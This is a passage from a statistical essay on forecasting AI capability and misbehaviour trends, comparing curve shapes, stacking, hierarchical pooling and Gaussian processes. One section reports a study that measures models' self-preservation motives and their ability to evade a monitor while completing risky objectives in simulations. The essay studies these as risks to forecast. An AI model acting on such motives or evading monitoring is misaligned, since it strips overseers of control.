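The 125-year figure is a threshold from the AI Futures forecasting group's work on automated coding. The straight line and the quadratic reach the nearer threshold 10 months apart and the farther one 31 months apart. The intervals within each shape only roughly double in length, so disagreement between shapes matters more at the farther threshold. A forecaster who gave the saturating curve a weight of 25% would have to accept a probability of nearly 25% that the horizon never reaches a month, so the forecast would have no average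 date.

Moss compared the fits by leave-one-out prediction. This method hides each result in turn, fits the curve to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability that the fit gave to the hidden result. The totals for the four shapes differed by at most about 6 points. A 6-point difference is not clearly a tie. One method that Yao and colleagues discuss turns such totals directly into weights, and it would give the higher-scoring shape about 400 times the weight of the lower-scoring one. But the totals have errors because they come from a finite sample. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the weights on many reweighted versions of the results and averaging them, which keeps the weights away from 0 and 1.

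This kind of test is also a weak check on the trend. If an analyst hides one AI model's result on one task, the model's results on the other tasks still show how able it is, whatever shape the trend has. Hiding every result from the newest AI models would be a harder test.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. A forecaster who included this curve in an average would get back the date they had assumed, with an interval that looked as though it came from data.

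A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more strongly curved shapes would probably fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, but their scores differed by only about 3 points, so the longer record did not settle the choice. AI models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, put a kink in the trend that none of the smooth curves fit well, which suggested that the trend had already changed once. Moss doubts that such old data are much use in a forecast, but they are the only evidence in the data set of what a break looks like.

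A separate dispute concerns the level of the curve. Moss calculated 80% time horizons about a tenth as long as METR's, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR also allowed for this variation, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mixed real differences in difficulty with errors in guessed task lengths. The dispute affects the forecast dates less than its size suggests. Averaging over all tasks of a given length, instead of taking a typical one, delays an 80% horizon of 125 years by 20 months under the straight line and by 10 months under the quadratic. Changing from the quadratic to the straight line delays it by 34 months for typical tasks.

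Moss warns that all these intervals are too narrow, since the calculation treats the human times as exact.

### Does an S-curve fit better?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same kind of data support a plateau. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 AI models that METR had classed as state of the art by November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had reported that S-curve fits put this point far in the future.

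Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, while METR's exponential curve had one of 340. The method of comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised squared errors in its logarithm. The comparison scores both curves on the horizon itself, so the longest horizons dominate the result. Predicting 8 minutes for a 4-minute horizon adds 16 to the total squared error, but missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256. The S-curve also has three coefficients to the exponential's two, and both curves are scored on the data used to fit them.

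Another result from Ge and colleagues shows how much the fitting method matters. They also fitted a more flexible exponential formula, with separate terms for basic ability and reasoning, which reduces to a plain exponential like METR's when the reasoning term is zero. If they had fitted it by minimising the reported error, it would have done at least as well as METR's curve. Instead, they fitted it to the probabilities of success on individual tasks, and its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. The reported errors therefore cannot be used to rank the shapes. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair, and that they meant to offer a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

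Later data count against this S-curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The longest horizon in METR's results in the summer of 2025 was under four hours, which implies a ceiling below eight hours. In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, on a newer version of the task suite. A plateau is still possible, because another S-curve with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling could fit the data. The early part of an S-curve is nearly exponential, so data from that part provide very little information about the ceiling.

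Ge and colleagues prefer to explain capability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, rather than with a single curve. They prove that in a simplified version growth is exponential before the earliest inflection point, slows as each technology matures, and stops after the last. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then diverged. Measurements of newer AI models could in principle show which forecast is right, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Whether growth continues after reasoning matures depends on whether developers find another technology as productive, which can't be inferred from a curve fitted to past horizons.

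### O-rings and small doses

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, when the joints of its booster rockets were at about 31°F. Rubber O-rings failed to seal one joint, hot gas escaped through it, and all seven crew members died. Engineers had O-ring data from 23 earlier flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F. The launch was about 22 degrees colder than any of those flights, which spanned a range of 28 degrees. Relative to the range of the data, that is about as far outside as score 15 is from scores 1 to 9.

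After the accident, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* fitted a logistic regression to those flights. The logit of the probability that hot gas erodes a joint's main O-ring was a straight line in temperature:

logit(p) = 8.3 − 0.17t

where t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and the pressure of the earlier leak test is 200 psi. This gives 33% per joint at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. The committee's 90% interval at 31°F ran from about 50% to 100%, and it remarked that extrapolating so far had added considerable uncertainty.

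That interval covers the uncertainty in the coefficients of one shape. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) also uses the shuttle as one of its two main examples. The paper was an early and influential case for averaging over structures, which include trend shapes and error distributions. Averaging can strongly affect the lower limit. Hot gas had eroded 7 of 138 main O-rings on the earlier flights, or 5%. If an analyst gave a 10% weight to the possibility that temperature has no effect, the 90% interval at 31°F would run from about 5% to 100%. The committee's 90% interval for the temperature coefficient excluded zero, so the data are evidence against this possibility. However, they provide no evidence against a curve that follows the fitted one down to 53°F and then levels off. Under such a curve, each of the six joints would still have a one-in-three chance of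 erosion.

Which shapes seem to fit also depends on which data people look at, as two plots in teaching material from the University of Waterloo (1995) show. The first plot includes only the seven flights with O-ring damage. The coldest and the warmest of these both had more than one incident, so a flat line or a U-shape looks reasonable. The second plot adds the 16 flights with no damage, all at 66°F or warmer, and risk then clearly falls as temperature rises.

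Toxicologists have a similar problem with small doses. They usually test animals at doses high enough to produce visible effects, then estimate the risk to people at doses hundreds or thousands of times lower. Draper says the form of a dose-response curve usually stays uncertain even in controlled experiments.

Suppose a substance harms 10% of animals at a dose of 10 units and 50% at 100 units. We can draw a straight line through both results in logits, or in probits, which use the normal distribution in place of the logistic. Halfway between the two doses on a logarithmic scale, the logit line gives a risk of 25% and the probit line 26%. At a dose of 0.1 units, the logit line gives 1 in 730 and the probit line 1 in 16,500. We could not afford to test enough animals in the observed range to reliably tell a 25% risk from a 26% risk, but the choice of line changes the low-dose risk by a factor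 of more than 20. Drawing the misbehaviour trend in logits was the same kind of choice.

### Shapes missing from the list

An average includes only the shapes that someone thought of. In Draper's other example, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts in 1980 to forecast oil prices. They used ten leading econometric formulas and twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Weighting the ten formulas equally under the reference scenario gives a forecast of about $39 a barrel for 1986, with a 90% range across the formulas of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13.

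The ten formulas disagreed a good deal, but under the reference scenario they used the same inputs, and averaging cannot correct an error that they all share. One of the eleven other scenarios was quite close to what happened. Draper observes that anyone who relied on the reference scenario in effect gave the others zero weight. He also cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

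Adding a third shape to the running example shows how much the list of shapes matters. This one follows the straight line up to score 9 and then stays at 8.3%. It fits the nine points exactly as well as the line does and has the same number of coefficients, so it gets the same weight. The weights become 0.37 for the line, 0.37 for the flat continuation and 0.27 for the quadratic. The variance between shapes at score 15 rises from 1.91 to 4.2, even though the data on the nine AI models are the same.

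A forecaster can't list every possible trend shape. Draper notes that with just ten yes-or-no observations, the set of all possible probability distributions has more than 1,000 dimensions. Any workable prior gives zero weight to most of these distributions, and data can't raise a weight of zero. A prior over curves that may bend or break at any point removes the need for a list, but the forecaster still has to assume how often and how far the curves bend.

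Listing several similar shapes can also distort the weights. If a forecaster scores a line, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, and gives each an equal prior, the three shapes that can accelerate start with 75% of the weight. Yao and colleagues show that adding a copy of a candidate to a Bayesian average doubles that candidate's prior weight, which can make the forecast worse.

More data from the same range of scores do not help, and can make the model average overconfident. With 900 AI models between scores 1 and 9 and no sign of curvature, the quadratic's BIC weight would fall to about 3%, and the 95% interval at score 15 would be close to the line's 27% to 73%. If evaluators found the curvature of 0.03 again, the line's weight would fall to almost zero and the interval would be 84% to 98%, which doesn't overlap with the first. The extra data give good evidence about curvature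 between 1 and 9, but the average treats it as equally good evidence about score 15. If the list of shapes leaves out the true curve, as it probably does, Bayesian model averaging eventually puts all its weight on whichever listed shape is closest to the true curve over the observed range.

### Stacking

Stacking drops the assumption that one of the listed shapes is true. Instead of asking which shape is most probable, it looks for the mixture that predicts best. Yao and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

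Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | the other data, shape k) )

where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Each term is the logarithm of the probability density that the mixture gives to one observation after fitting every shape to the rest.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4. They apply both methods to eight candidates, whose means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the sample grows, Bayesian model averaging gives all its weight to the candidate with a mean of 3, which is the nearest but still wrong. Stacking keeps a combination of candidates and predicts new data better, except in extremely small samples. Adding copies of a candidate does not affect stacking, because the set of possible mixtures stays the same. Stacking is also much less sensitive to vague priors for the coefficients, because it evaluates each shape after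 fitting it.

Stacking still produces a mixture of the listed forecasts. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo, 2018) repeats the original paper's point that a weighted sum cannot reproduce a truth that arises in some other way. If the true curve ran halfway between the line and the quadratic, the mixture at score 15 would combine a narrow distribution around 50% with a very wide one around 94%, and no choice of weights would produce a single narrow forecast centred between them.

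Nine AI models are also too few for leave-one-out scores to be reliable. Yao and colleagues found that these scores were a poor guide to accuracy on new data when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. The quadratic has four parameters, including the spread of the residuals, so it would need about 20 AI models.

Stacking has a more basic problem that a larger sample from the same range would not fix. It gives more weight to shapes that predict well where the data are. When we leave out one of the nine AI models, the others usually lie on both sides of it. We test extrapolation only when we leave out the AI model at score 1 or score 9, and each of these tests reaches just one point beyond the remaining data. Two shapes that do equally well on these tests can be 2.8 logits apart at score 15.

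*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) addresses part of this problem. A model that fits well on average can still predict poorly at a particular input, or when new inputs have a different distribution from the old ones. The method therefore lets the weights vary with the input, so that a shape can count for more where it has predicted well. A hierarchical prior pulls the local weights towards a common average, which stops them from following noise where data are sparse.

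This could be an improvement for an AI model inside the range. At score 15, however, the analyst has to extrapolate the weights as well as the curves. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the quadratic rise linearly from 0 at score 5 to 1 at score 9, where its weight is 73%. Continuing that line gives the quadratic a weight of 92% at score 15, though neither shape has been tested on any AI model beyond score 9.

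## How much can data from other model families help?

So far, a single trend line has described all nine invented AI models. But the models might come from several families, each a group from one developer or product line that shares an architecture and training approach. One family may misbehave more than the others at every capability score, or its misbehaviour may rise faster as capability increases. A forecaster with only two or three models from the family of interest then has to decide how much weight to give data from the other families.

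A hierarchical regression gives each family its own line:

logit(p) = aⱼ + bⱼ(x − 9) + error

Here aⱼ is the level of family j at score 9 and bⱼ is its slope. The levels come from one normal distribution and the slopes from another. The analyst estimates the means and spreads of these distributions together with the individual lines. The spread of the slopes, τ, determines how much the data on one family help estimate another family's slope.

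### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

Suppose the mean slope is 0.4, as in the running example, and slopes vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.1. One family's few AI models give a slope of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.2. No pooling ignores the other families and keeps 0.7. Complete pooling assumes that all families have the same slope and uses 0.4. Partial pooling averages the two values, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

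(0.4/0.1² + 0.7/0.2²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.2²) = 57.5/125 = 0.46

The standard deviation of the result is 1/√125, or about 0.09. The estimate moves most of the way to the mean because the typical measurement error here is twice the typical real difference between families, so most of the excess slope is probably noise. If the standard error were 0.05, partial pooling would give 0.64.

Suppose we also know that this family's level at score 9 is −2.4 logits, or 8.3%. The three treatments then give the following forecasts. The ranges include only the uncertainty about the slope.

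| Treatment | Slope | Rate at score 12 | Rate at score 15 | 95% range at score 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.70 ± 0.20 | 43% | 86% | 37–98% |
| Partial pooling | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 27% | 59% | 33–80% |
| Complete pooling | 0.40 | 23% | 50% | no width |

If the slopes come from the assumed distribution, partial pooling has the smallest average squared error of the three. But it lowers the forecast for the families that look most dangerous. If this family's true slope is 0.7, its rate at score 15 is 86%, which is above the partially pooled range. Such a family is very improbable under the normal distribution, because its slope is three standard deviations above the mean. Some analysts use a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, which pulls an extreme family's estimate toward the mean less when its own data are good.

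Pooling the levels can help too. Part of the residual standard deviation of 0.5 in the running example may come from differences between families. If the family contributes 0.4 and the individual AI model 0.3 (the squares add up to 0.25, which is 0.5 squared), testing one AI model from a family would reduce the standard deviation for the family's next model at a similar score from 0.5 to 0.38, and testing two would reduce it to 0.35.

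### A new family

Suppose we know a new family's level at one score but have no data on its slope, and we have precise slopes for four other families. The new slope varies around the mean slope with variance 0.1², and we estimate the mean from only four slopes, which adds 0.1²/4. The standard deviation of the new slope is then 0.1 × √1.25, or 0.112. Its contribution to the prediction's standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, reaching 0.34 logits three points past the known score and 0.67 logits six points past it. With the usual scatter of 0.5 logits between AI models, the total standard deviation is 0.60 logits at three points and 0.84 at six.

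This calculation assumed that τ was 0.1, but four families provide very little information about τ. If their slopes have a sample standard deviation of 0.1, the usual 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.06 to 0.37. A Bayesian forecast therefore depends heavily on the prior for τ. Every row below uses the same four slopes, places the new family at −2.4 logits at score 9, and again includes only slope uncertainty.

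| Assumption about τ | 95% half-width at score 15 (logits) | Range at score 12 | Range at score 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior worth ten more families with a spread of 0.05 | 0.94 | 16–33% | 28–72% |
| τ known to be 0.1 | 1.31 | 14–37% | 21–79% |
| Prior flat in the logarithm of τ | 2.13 | 9–47% | 11–89% |
| Prior flat in τ | 3.54 | 5–64% | 3–97% |

One flat prior gives an interval two-thirds wider than the other, though both look neutral. With only two families, the prior that is flat in τ would give no usable interval, because the data could not rule out very large spreads.

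Imprecise slopes make τ even harder to estimate. A common way to estimate τ² is to subtract the measurement variance from the observed variance of the slopes. If τ is really 0.1 and each of four slopes has a standard error of 0.2, this estimate is zero or negative about half the time. Software then usually sets τ to zero, which amounts to complete pooling, and the interval leaves out uncertainty that should grow with distance from the data. The prior that is flat in the logarithm of τ has a similar fault when slopes are noisy, because it puts all the posterior probability on τ = 0.

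An analyst can base a more informative prior on related measurements, such as how much the slopes for other kinds of misbehaviour vary between families. The analyst must then argue that the slopes for the misbehaviour being forecast vary to a similar degree, but readers can at least inspect that argument.

### Predicting the scores of larger AI models

Most tests of pooling data across model families concern benchmark scores rather than misbehaviour. Researchers usually try to predict the scores of a family's large models from those of its small ones, using model size (parameters) and amount of training text (tokens) as inputs.

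The Observational Scaling Laws method (Ruan et al., 2024) gives each model family its own intercept and slope. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sloth* that these are hard to estimate because there are often only three to five AI models per family. Ruan and colleagues therefore used an existing large model's results on some benchmarks to predict its results on others, instead of forecasting results for a model that nobody had trained.

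Sloth does attempt such forecasts. It treats scores on twelve benchmarks as mixtures of a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and instruction following. All families share the same slopes, which is complete pooling, but each family has its own intercept for each skill, and one AI model is enough to estimate a family's intercepts. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Sloth with only the smallest AI model from a family, then with the two smallest, and predicted the larger ones each time. Sloth often predicted better than the alternatives, including a single curve for all families.

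The targets were beyond the range of their own family's data. But the data included large AI models from the other families, so most targets were probably within the range of all families together. Sloth also makes point predictions without intervals. When Maia Polo and colleagues used it to plan how to spend a training budget, they allowed only model sizes and token counts within the range of the data, to avoid unreasonable predictions.

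A later method by several of the same researchers adds prediction intervals. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, apply partial pooling to the intercepts, which come from a common normal distribution, and keep one set of slopes for all families. They fitted it to 285 AI models in 170 families. To make an interval, a program repeatedly draws three things:

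- the shared coefficients, from a distribution that reflects their estimation error
- the family's intercepts, given the results of its smaller AI models
- a benchmark score, given the coefficients and intercepts

The middle 95% of the simulated scores is the prediction interval.

Cai and colleagues withheld about ten AI models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, but kept smaller models from the same families in the data. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the observed scores. This is encouraging, but it is an imprecise measure of coverage because the test covers only six families and a model's scores on different benchmarks tend to fall above or below the predictions together. The data also included Falcon 180B, which is more than twice as large as any withheld model, so the test did not extrapolate beyond the range of model sizes in the data.

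Most of the width of these intervals came from scatter in the scores. Estimation error added little, partly because the analysis assumes that every family has the same slope. With hundreds of AI models, the shared slopes are fairly precise. For example, the slope of common-sense reasoning on the logarithm of size is 0.84, with a standard error of 0.06. But the intervals omit the contribution from differences in slope between families, which reached 0.67 logits in the running example. Cai and colleagues suggest family-specific slopes as future work. Without them, intervals that work for a tenfold increase in size could be too narrow for a hundredfold increase.

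The count of 170 also overstates the number of independent families. Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates become accurate as the number of families grows, but the proof assumes that families are independent. Dozens of the 170 are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen2, and versions of the same model share most of their training. Cai and colleagues describe the families as a working grouping rather than a random sample.

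A third study, *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025), made predictions beyond the range of all its data. It covered 30 small language models with five widths and six depths. It used a hierarchical Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, to predict how each model's loss (prediction error) falls during training. Each curve varies around a mean curve that all the models share.

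In the most relevant test, Schram and colleagues withheld the largest AI models and predicted their curves without any data from them. They say they held out five models, but their figures for training compute are consistent with holding out only one. The largest model has about 1.6 billion parameters, which is about 1.5 times as many as the largest remaining model if they held out one, and more than three times as many if they held out five. Either way, the test went beyond the observed range of total size, although the data included the same widths and depths in other combinations.

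The average error over the curves was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for another hierarchical method. Schram and colleagues also scored each method by how much probability density it gave to the actual losses, which penalises overconfident forecasts. The two methods scored 0.80 and 0.87, where lower is better, but the first score had a standard deviation of 1.54 between runs, so its advantage was much less clear. Pooling therefore improved the central forecast without reliably improving the interval. All 30 AI models shared one architecture and one set of training text, so the test did not cover differences between developers.

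### Families and misbehaviour

Size and training data may predict misbehaviour less well than they predict benchmark scores, because developers try to change behaviour directly in post-training. Even among benchmark skills, Cai and colleagues found that instruction following had the weakest association with size and training data. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning greatly improved this skill, and changed it much more than size and training tokens did. A family's level can therefore matter a great deal for behaviour that developers train for.

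The most direct evidence on risk parameters comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They tested 13 AI models on 29 short tasks covering three factors:

- misaligned motives, such as self-preservation
- harmful capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks
- the ability to evade monitoring

Each factor gets a score from 0 to 1, and the loss-of-control score is the product of the three. This score was compared with failure rates in simulations of longer tasks, which covered 20 scenarios with 20 cases each. A failure meant the AI model completed a risky objective and a monitor, GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

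Across the 13 AI models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. With so few AI models, the approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.54 to 0.95. For individual pairs of an AI model and a scenario, using only the parts of the score relevant to that scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which corresponds to only about a third of the variance in failure rates. Using the score in a linear regression to predict one AI model's failure rate in one scenario would make the prediction interval only about 18% narrower than ignoring the score. For an AI model's average over all scenarios, the interval would be about 46% narrower.

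The simulations were separate from the short tasks, so the correlations are evidence that results on one kind of test carry over to another. Huang and colleagues used the same 13 AI models for both, so the correlations don't show whether results extrapolate to a more capable model.

Capability alone did not predict which AI models were riskier. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini 3 Pro's stronger tendency to evade monitoring. A regression on capability alone would give both models nearly the same forecast.

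A hierarchical regression could account for this contrast by giving each family its own level, but the study has too few AI models per family to estimate those levels well. Its 13 AI models come from eight developers, six of which contributed only one. With a single result from Google, we can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro is unusual or whether Google's AI models generally behave this way. Only Alibaba's Qwen line, with five models, has more than two points for estimating a slope.

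Models in the same family can also behave differently. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from the same developer, yet their attack rates in AISI's supply-chain tests are 1.8 logits apart. A forecaster who assumed that models from one developer differ by about 0.3 logits at equal capability would have to attribute nearly all of that gap to capability.

Training can also change a risk parameter while capability stays almost the same. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on examples that targeted its weakest areas, such as self-preservation and sycophancy. The model's average failure rate in the simulations fell from 32% to 25%, while its average score on five general benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. The drop in the failure rate is 0.34 logits, nearly as much as one point of capability adds in the running example.

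### Beyond the most capable family

Pooling is most useful for a family that lags behind the others. Suppose a developer's best model scores 5, and evaluators want to predict the misbehaviour rate of a successor that scores 9. Other families already have models that score 9, so the evaluators can estimate the common trend between 5 and 9 from data. They then only have to estimate how this family differs from the others.

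No family has any data at score 12, so the common trend there is an extrapolation, and adding more families would help very little. Even if we knew τ exactly, going from four families to 100 would only reduce the slope uncertainty from 0.67 to 0.60 logits at six points past a known score. It also wouldn't settle the shape of the trend. The straight line and the quadratic fitted earlier differ by 1.27 logits at score 12, and if the true trend bends upwards past score 9, it could do so in every family at once. The predictions of a hierarchical regression that assumes straight lines would then be too low for all of them.

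Partial pooling also assumes that families are exchangeable, meaning that we could reorder them, including the new one, without changing their joint distribution. Conformal prediction relies on a similar assumption about individual data points. Treating families as exchangeable is reasonable if we have no advance reason to expect the new family's level or slope to differ from the others'. A new training method is such a reason, and the spread among older families may then greatly understate how different the new family is.

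### A term for each generation

One remedy is to add another layer to the regression:

logit(p) = gₖ + aⱼ + bⱼ(x − 9) + error

The new term gₖ is a shift that applies to every AI model in generation k, meaning a group of AI models trained with broadly similar methods. The shifts come from their own distribution, so the forecast for a future generation allows for a new shift.

There have been very few generations, so the spread of their shifts is hard to estimate. A forecaster might count three: AI models with pre-training only, those with instruction tuning and human feedback, and those trained to reason at length. If we knew all three shifts exactly and their standard deviation was 0.5 logits, a prior flat in the logarithm of the spread would give a fourth generation's shift a 95% interval with a half-width of 2.5 logits. Uncertainty about this shift alone would make the interval at score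 12 run from 2% to 78%. With ten generations and the same standard deviation, the half-width would be 1.2 logits. Dividing the history more finely gives more generations, but neighbouring ones then differ less, so their spread is a poor guide to the effect of a major change.

Newer generations also tend to be more capable, which makes it hard to separate their shifts from the slope. Suppose the nine invented AI models belonged to three generations, with scores 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. If each generation had its own unrestricted shift, only comparisons within a generation would help estimate the slope. The sum of squared distances, Sxx, would fall from 60 to 6, and the standard error of the slope would rise from 0.065 to 0.20. Pooling the shifts recovers some of this precision, but how much depends on the spread between generations, which is hard to estimate from only three.

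Evaluators can learn more from AI models that differ in training method but have similar capability. Huang and colleagues tested three Qwen models with and without their reasoning mode. With reasoning on, scores for misaligned motives were 18% to 33% higher. This comparison measures the effect of a change in method more directly than a trend across generations can, although reasoning also raised some capabilities.

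A developer could arrange similar comparisons by applying a new training method to small AI models first. Suppose evaluators tested four pairs of models with scores between 5 and 8, and each pair had one model trained with the new method and one with the old. With a scatter of 0.5 logits per model, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.35 logits. The 95% half-width for the generation's shift would fall from 2.5 to about 0.7 logits. To use that figure at score 12, the forecaster would have to assume that the new method has the same effect on a much more capable model as on the small ones.

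## What can be assumed about a curve without fixing its shape?

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. An analyst specifies it by describing how smooth the curve is and how far it tends to stray, without writing a formula for the curve. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose one trend shape, as in a regression, or put weights on a short list of shapes, as in model averaging.

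Suppose f(x) is the underlying logit of the misbehaviour rate at capability score x. It follows a Gaussian process if its values at any set of scores have a joint normal distribution. Two functions define that distribution:

- the mean m(x), which is the value expected at score x before seeing any data
- the kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the curve's values at scores x and x′

A high covariance between scores 9 and 10 means that an AI model with a surprising result at 9 should change the forecast at 10 a good deal. After measuring logits y at the tested scores, with scatter s around the curve, the forecast at a new score x₀ is normal with

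mean = m(x₀) + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = k(x₀, x₀) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here K is the table of covariances between the tested scores, k lists the covariances between x₀ and each tested score, m lists the prior means at the tested scores, and I is the identity matrix. The forecast is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed results and their prior means. The variance is the prior variance minus the part that the data explain. This is the variance of the underlying curve, so a prediction interval for one AI model has to add s² to it.

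The measured logits y do not appear in the variance. If the kernel is fixed, nine erratic results give the same interval width as nine that lie on a line. Surprising data can widen the interval only if the analyst changes the kernel in response.

### Three kernels, three rates of widening

The most common kernel is the squared-exponential,

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

where σ is the typical distance of the curve from its prior mean and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which its values stay similar. With one exact observation, the variance formula gives, at distance d from it,

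σ²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

If ℓ is 3 points of capability, the variance reaches 63% of its ceiling at d = 3 and 98% at d = 6. After that it barely grows, so the forecast for an AI model 20 points beyond the data is about as certain as the forecast for one 6 points beyond.

Meanwhile, the central forecast returns to the prior mean. Suppose the prior mean is −4 logits, the average of the running example, and the only observation is −2.4 at score 9, a rate of 8.3%. The forecast is then 4.6% at score 12 and 2.2% at score 15. The constant prior mean makes the forecast predict that more capable AI models would misbehave less, which the analyst never intended. Using all nine AI models would change how quickly the forecast returns to the prior mean, but it would still end there.

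Other kernels extrapolate differently. With Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, the central forecast stays at the last value and the variance grows as σ²d, where σ² is now the variance added per point. In integrated Brownian motion, the slope of the curve takes a random walk. If we know the value and slope at the edge of the data, the central forecast continues in a straight line and the variance is σ²d³/3, where σ² is the variance the slope gains per point.

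The table scales all three kernels so that the curve has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits one point beyond the data.

| Distance beyond the data | Squared-exponential, ℓ = 3 | Brownian motion | Integrated Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 4.41 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 12.5 |

An analyst could not tell these kernels apart by checking forecasts one point ahead, but their standard deviations six points ahead differ by a factor of six.

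The earlier methods are also Gaussian processes, or close to them. For example, a straight line whose coefficients have independent normal priors centred on zero is a Gaussian process with kernel v₀ + v₁xx′, where v₀ and v₁ are the prior variances of the intercept and slope. So choosing a kernel is the same kind of decision as choosing a trend shape, but a kernel's assumptions are easier to overlook because no curve appears in its formula.

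### A straight line plus a departure

The covariance of a sum of independent parts is the sum of their covariances, so kernels can be added. This makes it possible to keep the linear trend and let the curve stray from it:

logit(p) = a + bx + g(x) + error

where g is a Gaussian process with a mean of zero. If g has a squared-exponential kernel, the curve eventually returns to some straight line. If g is an integrated Brownian motion, it can leave for good.

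Suppose the running example follows the straight line up to score 9 and its slope then begins to wander. With σ = 0.1, the slope typically changes by 0.1 over one point and by 0.24 over six. This departure from the line adds 0.09 to the forecast variance at score 12 and 0.72 at score 15, roughly doubling the variance at 15. The intervals below use the same multiplier as the regression, 2.365.

| σ, typical change in slope over one point | 95% interval at score 12 | 95% interval at score 15 | Typical distance from the best line if the slope wandered as much inside the data |
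|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5–61% | 12–88% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.8–64% | 5.7–94% | 0.11 logits |
| 0.2 | 3.3–72% | 1.1–99% | 0.22 logits |

The last column shows why we can't tell from the nine AI models whether the slope varies. If it had also varied between scores 1 and 9, the fitted line would have accounted for most of the variation, and the remaining departure from the line would be much smaller than the ordinary scatter of 0.5 logits. The residual standard deviation would rise from 0.50 to about 0.51 or 0.55, a small change compared with its standard error of about 0.13 with nine points. These intervals are also a little too narrow, because a slope that varied within the data would already be uncertain at score 9.

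Analysts often choose σ and ℓ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which depends on the kernel only through K. Every entry in K is a covariance between two tested scores, so the marginal likelihood would be unchanged if we replaced the kernel with one that is identical up to score 9 but lets the curve vary ten times as much beyond it. The data therefore help with extrapolation only if the analyst assumes that the curve behaves beyond score 9 as it did before.

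That assumption is easier to judge in terms of slopes than of σ. With σ = 0.1, the slope at score 15 has a 95% range of roughly −0.1 to 0.9. With σ = 0.2, the range is about −0.6 to 1.4, so each additional point of capability could reduce misbehaviour quite sharply or multiply its odds by four. Someone who knows how developers train AI models may have a view on which range is more reasonable.

### The discrepancy term

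Engineers and climate scientists face the same problem when they use a computer simulation that they know to be imperfect. The standard treatment comes from Kennedy and O’Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who tried it on measurements from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In the notation of Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, it is

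y(x) = ρ·m(x, θ) + d(x) + ε(x)

Here y(x) is a measurement under conditions x, m is the simulator's output when its unknown parameters equal θ, ρ is an unknown constant, and the last term is measurement error. The discrepancy d(x) is the difference between reality and the simulator that remains at the best θ, and it usually has a Gaussian-process prior.

Without d, an analyst has to attribute every misfit to noise or to the value of θ, and the estimate of θ becomes more precise as data accumulate even if the simulator is wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted predictions that correct for any inadequacy in the simulator that shows up in the data, but there are no data at score 12 in which an inadequacy could show up.

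Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied how well the method works in a deliberately simple case. A set of slides on the same example, *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), gives the equation as

zᵢ = βxᵢ + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

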